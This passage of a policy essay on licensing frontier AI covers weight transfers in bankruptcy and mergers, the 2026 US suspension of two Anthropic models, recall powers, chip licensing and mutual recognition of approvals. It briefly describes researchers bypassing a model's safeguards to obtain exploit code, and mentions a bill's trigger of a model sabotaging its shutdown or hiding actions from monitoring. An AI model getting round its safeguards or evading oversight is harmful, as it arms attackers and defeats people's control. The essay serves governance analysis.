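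More than 30 states objected to the sale at first, and some argued that their genetic-privacy laws required customers' consent. The company answered that bankruptcy law overrode state limits on selling personal data, as long as its own privacy policy allowed the sale. Judge Brian Walsh of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri disagreed (*In re 23andMe Holding Co*). He held that a bankrupt business generally has to obey the same transfer laws as any other seller, since otherwise it could ignore the laws on selling guns or human organs. Bankruptcy law does, however, override laws that take property away because its owner is insolvent.

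Walsh nevertheless approved the sale on 27 June 2025, after finding that it complied with the state laws. The buyer, a non-profit called TTAM created by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, paid $305 million. It promised to keep the privacy policy, let customers delete their data, and accept limits on future sales. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reported that California appealed, but a district judge let the sale go ahead.

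This was a fairly easy case because the buyer kept the same business and was led by the seller's founder. Prince, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy*, expect the next buyer of such data to have no connection to the seller and perhaps weaker protections.

If the state laws had blocked the sale, 23andMe could have used a reorganisation plan to make TTAM its owner. The data would have stayed with the company, so the laws on transferring it would not have applied. Walsh estimated that this would have cost perhaps $20 million. A rule that covered only the sale of weights could be avoided in the same way, by selling the developer instead.

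An independent privacy expert wanted TTAM to accept a duty not to use the data against customers' interests. Judge Walsh thought the idea would protect people well, but he declined to impose it because he had no power to create the body that would enforce it. A bankruptcy judge would be even less able to supervise the security of frontier weights.

### Recent AI deals

*xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that SpaceX merged with xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. Elon Musk ran both companies, so a rule that covered only changes in who was ultimately in charge might not have applied to the merger. The FCC's rule for satellite licences, which FindLaw reproduces, also covers any change in a controlling ownership interest, so it would be more likely to apply.

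The same question could soon arise again, because Musk is discussing a merger of SpaceX and Tesla (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*). According to Parekh (2026, *AI*), he holds 84% of the votes in SpaceX and 20% in Tesla, and would hold perhaps 74% in a combined company. He would remain in control, so a full review of his fitness would add little. The authority should still be notified and check which Tesla employees and systems could access the weights.

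SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor is a simpler case. *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reported its completion in August. If Cursor's maker had held a licensed model, SpaceX would have needed the authority's consent. The authority could have decided quickly because it would already have assessed SpaceX as a developer.

Some deals transfer a developer's staff and technology without a sale of the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own large models, and paid for a licence to use those models, reportedly for a total of about $650 million. Microsoft didn't buy the company, so a change-of-control rule would not have applied, although Britain's competition regulator decided that the deal counted as a merger and cleared it. A training licence would have needed two other rules, one requiring Microsoft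 to get consent before receiving a copy of any licensed weights, and one requiring Inflection to show that it could still meet its licence conditions after losing most of its staff.

Governments can also undo a purchase after it has closed. Meta bought Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents with Chinese founders, for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025. In April 2026 China ordered Meta to reverse the deal on national security grounds. The order reportedly came from the National Development and Reform Commission (Telecompaper, *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*). By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since the purchase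 (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

The companies had been connected for more than five months before Meta separated their systems. If Manus had owned frontier weights, Meta could have copied them on the first day, and no one enforcing a later order could have proved that every copy was gone. A licence rule would have required consent before the deal closed. China seems to be moving towards requiring prior consent. InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026) relays reports that leading Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and ByteDance, will need government approval before they accept American investment.

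More than one government may also want a say in a sale. Manus had moved to Singapore before the sale, but China still intervened. An international licence would have to specify whose consent is required.

### Clauses for a training licence

The first clause has to cover the company as well as the file:

> Nobody may take over this licence, obtain the weights or a copy of them, or gain control of the developer without the authority's written consent. This also applies to mergers, court-ordered sales and reorganisation plans. A lender may take security over the weights but needs a licence to take possession of them.

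A licence binds only its holder, so someone who bought the weights could ignore its terms without breaking any rule. To prevent this, the law behind the licence must also forbid anyone to possess the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model without authorisation.

The second clause tells bidders what they have to show:

> The authority will consent if the buyer could obtain the same approvals itself, accepts all existing conditions, and will keep the weights where the authority can inspect them and the courts will enforce its orders. It will decide within 30 days of a complete application.

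The deadline matters because bankruptcy sales move fast. 23andMe's final bidding round took place on 13 June, and the judge approved the winner two weeks later. Walsh noted that the hearing sometimes comes only a few days after the auction. The authority could save time by vetting likely bidders before the auction.

A sale also creates new chances for theft, since bidders want to inspect what they are buying:

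> The developer will maintain the approved security until a sale closes. Before training, the developer will place enough money in a trust to cover twelve months of these security costs. Bidders may test the model over a supervised connection but may not receive the weights.

The developer has to set the money aside before the run, while it still has some. Similarly, nuclear law requires a buyer of licensed nuclear material to provide information about how it will pay for decommissioning.

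The last clause is for weights that nobody suitable wants:

> If the developer can no longer keep the weights secure, an approved custodian will take them. If no buyer qualifies within 90 days, the authority may order the weights deleted.

A loss of security triggers the clause, and that could also happen to a solvent company. A clause triggered by insolvency would be open to the objection that bankruptcy law overrides it.

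### A bankrupt developer with a foreign bidder

Suppose the invented applicant borrowed $3 billion of its $5 billion, trained the model, and then lost its customers to a better model. It files for bankruptcy in the United States. A company in a country outside the licensing system offers $1.5 billion for the weights, and a licensed American developer offers $0.6 billion. The creditors prefer the higher offer.

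Without transfer clauses, the authority would have little power over the sale. The American government might block it under export law or its powers over foreign investment, but the licence would bind only a bankrupt company that no longer held the weights. If there is a 20% chance that the foreign buyer publishes or leaks the weights, then using the earlier figure of $10 billion for the expected harm of publication, the sale would create $2 billion in expected harm while raising an extra $0.9 billion for the creditors.

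With the clauses in place, the authority refuses consent because it can't inspect or punish the foreign buyer. The creditors could argue that bankruptcy law overrides the refusal. Walsh's reasoning goes against them, although other courts don't have to follow a bankruptcy judge. The creditors could instead offer the foreign company the developer's shares under a reorganisation plan, as 23andMe might have done, but the first clause covers that. They could also complain that the authority is punishing the developer for being bankrupt, but the authority can reply that it would have refused the same buyer a year earlier.

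The clauses are weakest when the weights are stored abroad. If the developer rented its chips in another country, the cloud company there may have the weights on its machines and be owed money by the developer, and a local court may care little about an American licence. The rule on where a buyer may keep the weights should therefore also apply to the developer, from the first day of training.

Lenders will charge for these requirements. If they see a 10% chance of bankruptcy, and the clauses would then cost them the $0.9 billion difference between the bids, their expected loss is $90 million, or 3% of the loan. That is noticeable but unlikely to stop a project of this size. The review itself costs less, because a 30-day wait takes about $33 million off the American bid if the weights lose their value evenly over 18 months.

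If the American developer withdraws, the custodian takes over. Keeping the weights allows a later sale but risks theft. At a 0.5% monthly chance of theft, and the same $10 billion of expected harm if the thief publishes them, each month of custody adds $50 million in expected harm. Waiting for another $0.6 billion bid is worthwhile only while the monthly chance of finding a qualified buyer is above about 8%. After 90 days without a buyer, the authority should normally order deletion, and its inspectors would have to look for backups and old checkpoints as well as the final weights. The inspectors will need help from engineers who know where those copies are, so the trust should also pay a few engineers to stay until the search is finished.

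## Suspending, recalling and re-examining models already approved

An authority takes less risk in approving a model if it can withdraw the approval later. In the $5 billion example, the hosted service and fine-tuning earn $18 billion but have a one-in-ten chance of causing $60 billion of harm, so launching untested yields $7 billion on average after training costs. If the authority could shut down a dangerous service after a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the income, the average would rise to about $10.8 billion (0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × (1.8 − 6) − 5). A perfect test that delayed the launch by a month would yield only $10.3 billion.

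Shutting down a model works only if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice. If half of the harm came before the shutdown, the average would be 9.1. If the model helped one person release one pathogen, shutting it down afterwards might not prevent any harm.

### What each measure can achieve

A suspension temporarily stops people from using a model. A recall ends its use for good and is meant to get existing copies deleted or disabled. A restriction leaves the model available to some users, or for some tasks. Scheduled re-evaluation means testing an approved model again on an agreed date, after which the authority may order one of the other measures or do nothing.

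| Measure | Hosted model | Copies held by business customers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Takes effect within hours | Works if every customer switches its copy off | Can stop downloads from large platforms, but existing copies keep running |
| Recall | The developer deletes the weights or locks them away | Customers delete their copies, but nobody can prove that none remain | Not possible |
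| Restriction | Works by account, country or type of request | Depends on contracts and inspections | Cloud companies can enforce it, but only on their own machines |
| Re-evaluation | Can lead to a fix that reaches all users at once | Can lead to a fix that some customers don't install | Can warn defenders and inform the decision on the next model |

When a developer lets a business customer, such as a bank or a cloud company, run a model on the customer's own machines, the customer holds a copy. An authority that wants to be able to recall such a model should approve each holder in advance and keep a list of holders.

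### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations for defensive work. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos models under that programme.

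Fable 5 had already been through a kind of review. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards before launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to Anthropic had told Reuters the government approved the release.

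Researchers at Amazon then found a way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about what happened when the government raised this with Anthropic on Friday 12 June. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says officials asked the company to fix the problem or pull the model, and that it refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that in the first call the government gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

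The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model, even inside the United States. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

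Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. It ran the same tasks on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight models it names could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. An administration official, however, told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the Mythos version. The government has published no evidence for this. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its claim, unlike the official's, is specific enough for others to check.

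On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to receive Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign staff to use it again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique reported by Amazon over 99% of the time, and that the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The lack of detail matters because someone who can retry freely will probably get past even a 99% block eventually. CAISI, the government's testing office, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

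The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, so some routine coding and debugging now goes to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no rate for these false alarms, but if a service handles 100 million coding requests a day, an extra 0.5% would send 500,000 harmless requests to the weaker model. Developers can reduce false alarms later. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update to separate filters cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

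Anthropic committed to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious bypasses, dedicate staff and computing to joint research, and help develop a common industry standard. Lutnick's letter also records a promise to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, quote his warning that the department may reimpose controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments. For this one company, the voluntary review now came with terms much like continuing licence conditions.

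### Speed, evidence, notice and appeal

The case leaves little doubt that a government can get a hosted model switched off worldwide within hours, in this instance three days after launch. Restoring it took much longer. Security experts told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that fixing this kind of problem takes weeks and that new bypasses may still emerge. An authority therefore can't require a model to be free of bypasses before restoring it, because no model would meet that condition.

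The order was much more severe than the evidence supported. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that a private letter of this kind needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The most useful check was to give the same tasks to other models. This was fairly quick, and Anthropic had done a version of it by the evening of 12 June.

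However, an authority sometimes has to suspend a service before it has checked a reported problem. The case for doing so is strong for a few days but weakens quickly. The service in the $5 billion example earns about $33 million a day. Suppose a newly reported bypass has a 5% chance of exposing a serious attack ability and that, if it does, each further day of service would do $1 billion of harm. A day's suspension then prevents an expected $50 million of harm and is worth its cost. If three days of testing lower the chance to 1%, another day's suspension prevents an expected $10 million of harm, and the service should reopen.

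Anthropic had at most a few hours' notice, and its customers had none. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask when officials had first raised their concerns, whether the developer had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to restore access. A licence should cover all of these points in advance.

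The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, but the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers. An order confined to the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, but it would have denied access to foreign employees who might have been needed to fix the problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a model's answer to a foreign user is probably not a "release" of the technology under the export rules. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, made a similar argument when it sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The controls ended a week later. An authority that approves models needs an explicit power to suspend them, and suspensions should be open to challenge in a court that can rule while they are still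 in force.

### European and American recall powers

*Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can make any safety commitments the developer offers there binding. The Commission prefers informal technical talks and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

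The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request. An evaluation must raise a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can require new safety measures on that ground, but the article oddly doesn't repeat that phrase for a recall. General European law would still require a recall to be proportionate.

The fine may also be too small. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $12 billion a year and makes a fifth of it in Europe. The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $360 million, less than two months of its European sales. A European recall also applies only to the European market, so a model withdrawn there could still be used in attacks from elsewhere.

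In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the June letter, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. It has not become law. Under the text he posted, large developers would have to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the model down entirely. The Homeland Security secretary could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, or a model sabotaging its own shutdown or hiding its actions from monitoring.

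The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, silence would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This is far more recourse than Anthropic had in June, but the bill would probably not have covered that case, because researchers found the bypass through testing, which the bill excludes, and nobody reported any deaths or damage. A government worried about a bypass like that would again use export law.

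The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing and that companies offer through a hosted service or something similar. It therefore does little about published weights, and it would not cover the cheaply distilled model in the earlier example. Its highest fine, $20 million a day for defying an order, is less than the $33 million a day the hypothetical service earns. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, and most companies would obey long before that.

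### How drug regulators withdraw approval

Drug regulators have decades of experience with products that proved more dangerous than they seemed at approval. Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. In 2004 a trial testing whether it prevented growths in the colon found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it. Researchers discovered the danger because they were still running a controlled study five years after approval, which is a strong argument for scheduled re-evaluation of approved models.

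A company is less likely to complete a promised study once it has its approval, and even a completed study may not lead to quick action. The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker ran another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but Makena kept its approval until April 2023, partly because the company was entitled to a hearing. An authority could avoid this by making an approval lapse on a fixed date unless the developer has delivered the study.

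Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, is closer to the Mythos case. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because some patients had developed a rare brain infection. It returned in 2006 under a programme that registers every patient and prescriber, which let the patients who needed it most take it again while doctors watched for the infection. Lutnick's list of approved organisations served a similar purpose, but critics said the selection was unfair and not transparent.

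American law also allows the health secretary to suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, provided the company gets prompt notice and an expedited hearing. Health secretaries have hardly ever used this power, but it is a good model for AI. A licence for the $5 billion model might say:

> The authority may suspend the service for up to 72 hours on credible evidence of a serious danger. It must show the developer that evidence when the suspension begins, in confidence if necessary. The suspension then ends unless the authority has reproduced the problem and shown that it gives users a dangerous ability they could not easily get elsewhere. The developer may ask a court for a ruling within seven days.

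The comparison with drugs doesn't hold for published weights, because copies remain usable after a model is withdrawn. A drug that leaves the market soon disappears from homes as well, because patients use up their pills.

### When to examine a model again

An authority shouldn't have to wait for an emergency. The approval can list the events that lead to a new examination.

| Event | What to test | What happens meanwhile |
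|---|---|---|
| New post-training | Dangerous abilities and refusals | The old version stays in service |
| New tools | The model together with the tools | The tools stay disconnected |
| A discovered bypass | What the bypass lets people do | Anything from a quiet fix to a short suspension |
| Elapsed time | Everything, with the latest testing methods | The service continues |

Post-training and new tools are the easier cases because the developer chooses when to introduce them. Customers can keep using the approved version during the tests, so a delay only postpones the improvement. New tools need a separate test because a model that can only describe an attack may be able to carry it out once it has a browser and a place to run code.

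When a bypass is found in a model already in use, the authority has to decide how serious it is. Anthropic proposes scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would get a mixed result. By Anthropic's account it added almost nothing, but it was also very simple, since it essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A regulator's level of concern should depend mostly on the added ability, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about that, so someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

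The authority also has to hear about the bypass. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most laboratories exclude bypasses from the programmes through which outsiders report security flaws. Anthropic opened a channel for Fable 5 after the suspension, but only for cyber bypasses and without paying for reports. A licence could require a channel that covers every kind of dangerous ability, and require that serious reports go to the authority at the same time as the laboratory.

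Regular re-examination is meant to find dangers that nobody has reported. Suppose an unnoticed problem has a 4% chance of appearing each year and does $1 billion of harm a month until a review finds it, and each review costs $20 million.

| Reviews per year | Expected harm before discovery | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $120 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| 4 | $60 million | $80 million | $140 million |
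| 12 | $20 million | $240 million | $260 million |

Three or four reviews a year would be about right on these figures, which is close to how often Anthropic publishes its risk reports (every three to six months). If reviews missed half the problems, the expected harm would be considerably higher, and some of the money would be better spent improving the tests.

### Users who depend on the model

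Legion LegalTech described Fable 5 in its complaint as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A law firm's software can probably survive two weeks of disruption, but a hospital that used the model to check prescriptions might find it harder to cope. An authority that knows this will hesitate to suspend even a dangerous model.

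The simplest precaution is to keep the previous approved model ready, provided it doesn't have the problem that caused the suspension. Suspending the newer model frees its chips, so the developer mainly needs to keep the older weights and software in working order. Fable 5 already sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and a developer could redirect a whole service the same way. Lieu's bill would have the secretary consider requiring developers to be able to switch to an older model, and would require developers to tell users about an order as far as practicable. Customers should also prepare. A hospital, for example, should test its prescription checks on the older model before it has to rely on them.

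Another precaution is to know who the important users are. The complaint in June concerned Fable's safeguards, but organisations using Mythos 5 to defend networks also lost access to it for two weeks. If Anthropic had already verified those organisations and the nationality of their staff, it could have kept at least some of them connected. Checking identities in advance lets an authority restrict a model it would otherwise have to suspend. Foreign customers will still worry about who controls the list. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to secure its own AI.

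### Chip permissions that expire

All these measures assume that the developer obeys. An authority that doubts this could arrange for the chips to stop working automatically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work only while they hold a valid licence, called offline licensing.

In a simple version, the manufacturer builds a code-checking key into each chip. The authority sends a signed message that lets that chip do 30 days of work, or a set number of operations. The chip verifies the signature, counts down and stops at zero unless a new message arrives. A technician can load the message by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The developer has to stop unless the authority renews, unlike under an ordinary licence, which lets it continue until the authority acts. If someone steals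 a cluster at a random point in the 30 days, it will run for another 15 days on average.

The same feature makes failures dangerous. If the authority's signing system broke down for a day, about 3% of the chips would stop if their expiry dates were spread evenly over the month, and all of them might if they expired on the same date. Anyone who stole the signing key could license any chip. O'Gara and colleagues also regard physical tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem. Chips already in data centres don't have the feature.

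Such a permission also applies to a chip rather than a model, so refusing to renew it would stop everything running on the same machines, including the older model that customers were supposed to fall back on. Blocking only the dangerous model would require chips that can identify it, which is much harder, especially when the weights are published and anyone can alter them.

Expiring chip permissions suit the $5 billion training run better than the service that follows. During the run, one developer uses a whole cluster for one purpose, so refusing to renew the permissions stops the run and little else. An order to the developer of a hosted service takes effect within hours, while a chip with a newly issued permission could keep running for a month.

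## Whether states should accept one another's deployment approvals

The June 2026 order was able to switch off two models worldwide because their developer was American. Other governments don't have that power over a foreign developer, but they must decide whether to let its model into their markets. Suppose an international body has reviewed the $5 billion training run, and the developer's home government has tested the finished model and approved the hosted service. The developer now wants customers in four more countries.

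### Three arrangements and the cost of an error

The five states could each run their own tests and decide separately. They could agree on mutual recognition, in which the home state's approval is valid in all five without a repeat review. Or they could share their test results but still decide separately.

Suppose that one dangerous model in ten hides its abilities from every tester, and that each state's testers independently catch eight-ninths of the rest. Each state then catches 80% of dangerous models.

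| Arrangement | Chance that at least one state approves the dangerous model | Chance that all five approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | 50% | 10% |
| Mutual recognition | 20% | 20% |
| Shared results, if every state acts on a warning | 10% | 10% |

Separate decisions work fairly well when the danger is bad medical advice, because the harm from a mistaken approval falls on the state that made it, and its voters can punish the officials responsible. They are the worst of the three options when the danger is cyberattack. A customer in one state can attack a hospital in another, so a mistaken approval by any of the five governments exposes all five states.

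Under mutual recognition, four states are exposed to errors by officials they can't dismiss. They are also affected when the home state is too strict. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the American order of June cut off people defending networks in partner countries.

Sharing results costs more in testing, but not every state needs to test. On the earlier figures, the model has a one-in-ten chance of causing $60 billion of harm, and a full review costs $20 million. A second state's review cuts the share of dangerous models that get through from 20% to about 11%, which prevents an expected $530 million of harm. Three more reviews would cost $60 million and cut the share only to 10%, preventing another $67 million of expected harm. Two thorough reviews are enough, so states could take turns as reviewers. The two reviewing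 states should test at the same time, because each month of delay costs the developer about $1 billion in sales.

### Certifying the regulator instead of the model

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes inspecting states' regulators so that other states can rely on them more safely. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, not individual models or companies. It would certify a country if its laws met an international minimum standard and its regulator could enforce them. A small country without its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

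In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified state would require three kinds of licence. The first is for projects, and covers both development and deployment of models above a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations. The other two are for companies that train large models and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.

Before training, the developer would tell its national regulator about the training method, the data and the hardware. The developer or an outside party would assess the risks, and the regulator could check that the run used the declared chips. Data centres would be barred from renting chips to unlicensed companies or for unlicensed projects. For deployment, the regulator would control access to the model and require measures against forbidden fine-tuning, export and copying of the weights. Trager and colleagues don't specify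 whether the regulator would approve development and deployment together or separately, so their scheme fits either of the first two views. They expect the computing threshold to need adjusting, and by 2026 it was already very low.

Certified states would enforce the certificate through trade. They would refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified state, so a carmaker that had designed its brakes with such a model might be unable to sell the car in certified states. Certified states could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified ones. In the stronger version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to get its certificate. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. With these laws in place, the punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to make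 an effort to avoid imposing it.

Trager and colleagues base this on existing practice. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately checks other countries' regulators against ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator falls short.

For countries with leading developers, the main attraction of accepting one another's approvals is that their own regulators would examine the companies, so foreign inspectors would not see their training methods. The international organisation would still need some technical knowledge to write good standards. Trager and colleagues suggest protecting that knowledge as the International Atomic Energy Agency protects states' intelligence, by limiting who sees it and receiving some of it in private briefings.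 States that exchanged test results would need similar rules, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network is useful to attackers.

Trager and colleagues concede that trade restrictions are harder to apply to software than to aircraft. A customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a brake. The restrictions also work only if large markets adopt them, and they warn that the departure of a few key markets could weaken or end the stronger version. A small country that refused goods made with American AI would probably hurt itself more than it hurt the United States.

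Belfield's 2024 scheme is a later proposal of the same type. It distinguishes more clearly between approving training and approving release, but it shares the limitation that a competent regulator can still approve a dangerous product. The FAA, for example, would presumably have passed any such audit in 2018, a year after it certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

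Aviation authorities rely on one another's approvals. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper that South Africa presented to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), quotes one treaty rule that requires this. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognise the certificate of airworthiness that another state has issued for an aircraft on its register, as long as the requirements for the certificate meet ICAO's minimum standards. An Indian airliner can therefore land in Paris without French engineers examining it first.

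Before a French airline can register a new American type of aircraft in France, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to approve the design. In this process, called validation, EASA starts from the approval given by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and examines selected parts of the design itself. How much it examines depends largely on how much it trusts the FAA. The EU and the United States have had a safety agreement since May 2011. EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that under this agreement EASA had examined less and less of what the FAA had approved, according to the aviation news service AIN (2021).

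The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, and other authorities relied heavily on its work. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total (Fortune, 2020). Investigators identified the main contributing cause as MCAS, a flight-control program that could push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. EASA banned it from European airspace on 12 March, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March. Authorities that had accepted the American approval thus stopped relying on it before the FAA grounded the aircraft.

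AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) lists four conditions that EASA then set for the aircraft's return. EASA would certify Boeing's changes without delegating any of the work to the FAA. It would review other safety-critical systems, including areas the 2011 agreement had left to the FAA. It also wanted both accidents to be fully understood and pilots to be adequately trained. According to Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings*, the FAA did not dispute Europe's right to do this and said that each government would make its own decision.

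The FAA published its final approval of the modified Boeing 737 Max on 20 November 2020. EASA ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions before clearing the aircraft on 27 January 2021, as AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reported. Aviation Today (2021) quoted Ky as saying that EASA had "started from scratch" on the original safety assessments.

The change continued after the MAX case. Ky said that EASA had stopped reducing its involvement in American projects and would make its own safety assessments. According to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency set to re-certify 737 MAX*, authorities around the world had previously accepted FAA decisions almost automatically, but EASA would now certify the critical systems of American aircraft itself, beginning with Boeing's 777X. The treaty and the 2011 agreement remained in force, and EASA kept the validation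 procedure but did more of the work itself.

The passengers who died were on Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, so the American regulator's error first harmed people in countries that had relied on it. That is a serious objection to mutual recognition, but it is less clear that a fuller European review in 2017 would have prevented the crashes. EASA did its thorough review later, when it knew where to look. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a second regulator relying on Boeing for information might also have missed the problem.

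For AI, this suggests that a second state's testers need their own access to the model, not just the developer's documents or the home state's report, and that a state which accepts foreign approvals should keep enough experts to be able to stop at short notice. China and EASA could act within two days because they had staff able to judge the risk. Most governments have nobody who could do the same for a frontier model.

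### How far governments cooperate on AI testing

According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have similar bodies. In late 2024 the British and American institutes both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release, and published joint reports. Institutes from several countries have also run joint exercises to develop common methods. None of this testing led to an approval decision, because the institutes had no power to approve or refuse a model.

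The British institute cannot demand access either. It depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. It also turned out to depend on the American government in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had tested them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. When asked why, a senior official began, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to American organisations.

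On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again share models with the institute before release, but the administration changed its position in three weeks and could do so again.

Two days later, Conner listed several open questions about the unpublished American framework, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The October reversal suggests that it doesn't prevent sharing with Britain, at least for now. Outsiders can't tell whether the same applies to France, Japan or Kenya, or whether the American review has to come first. A government that wanted to recognise American approvals would also have to accept them without knowing what tests they were based on. It would still have to deal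 with Chinese models itself, because the framework relies on developers wanting the American government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that", a source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

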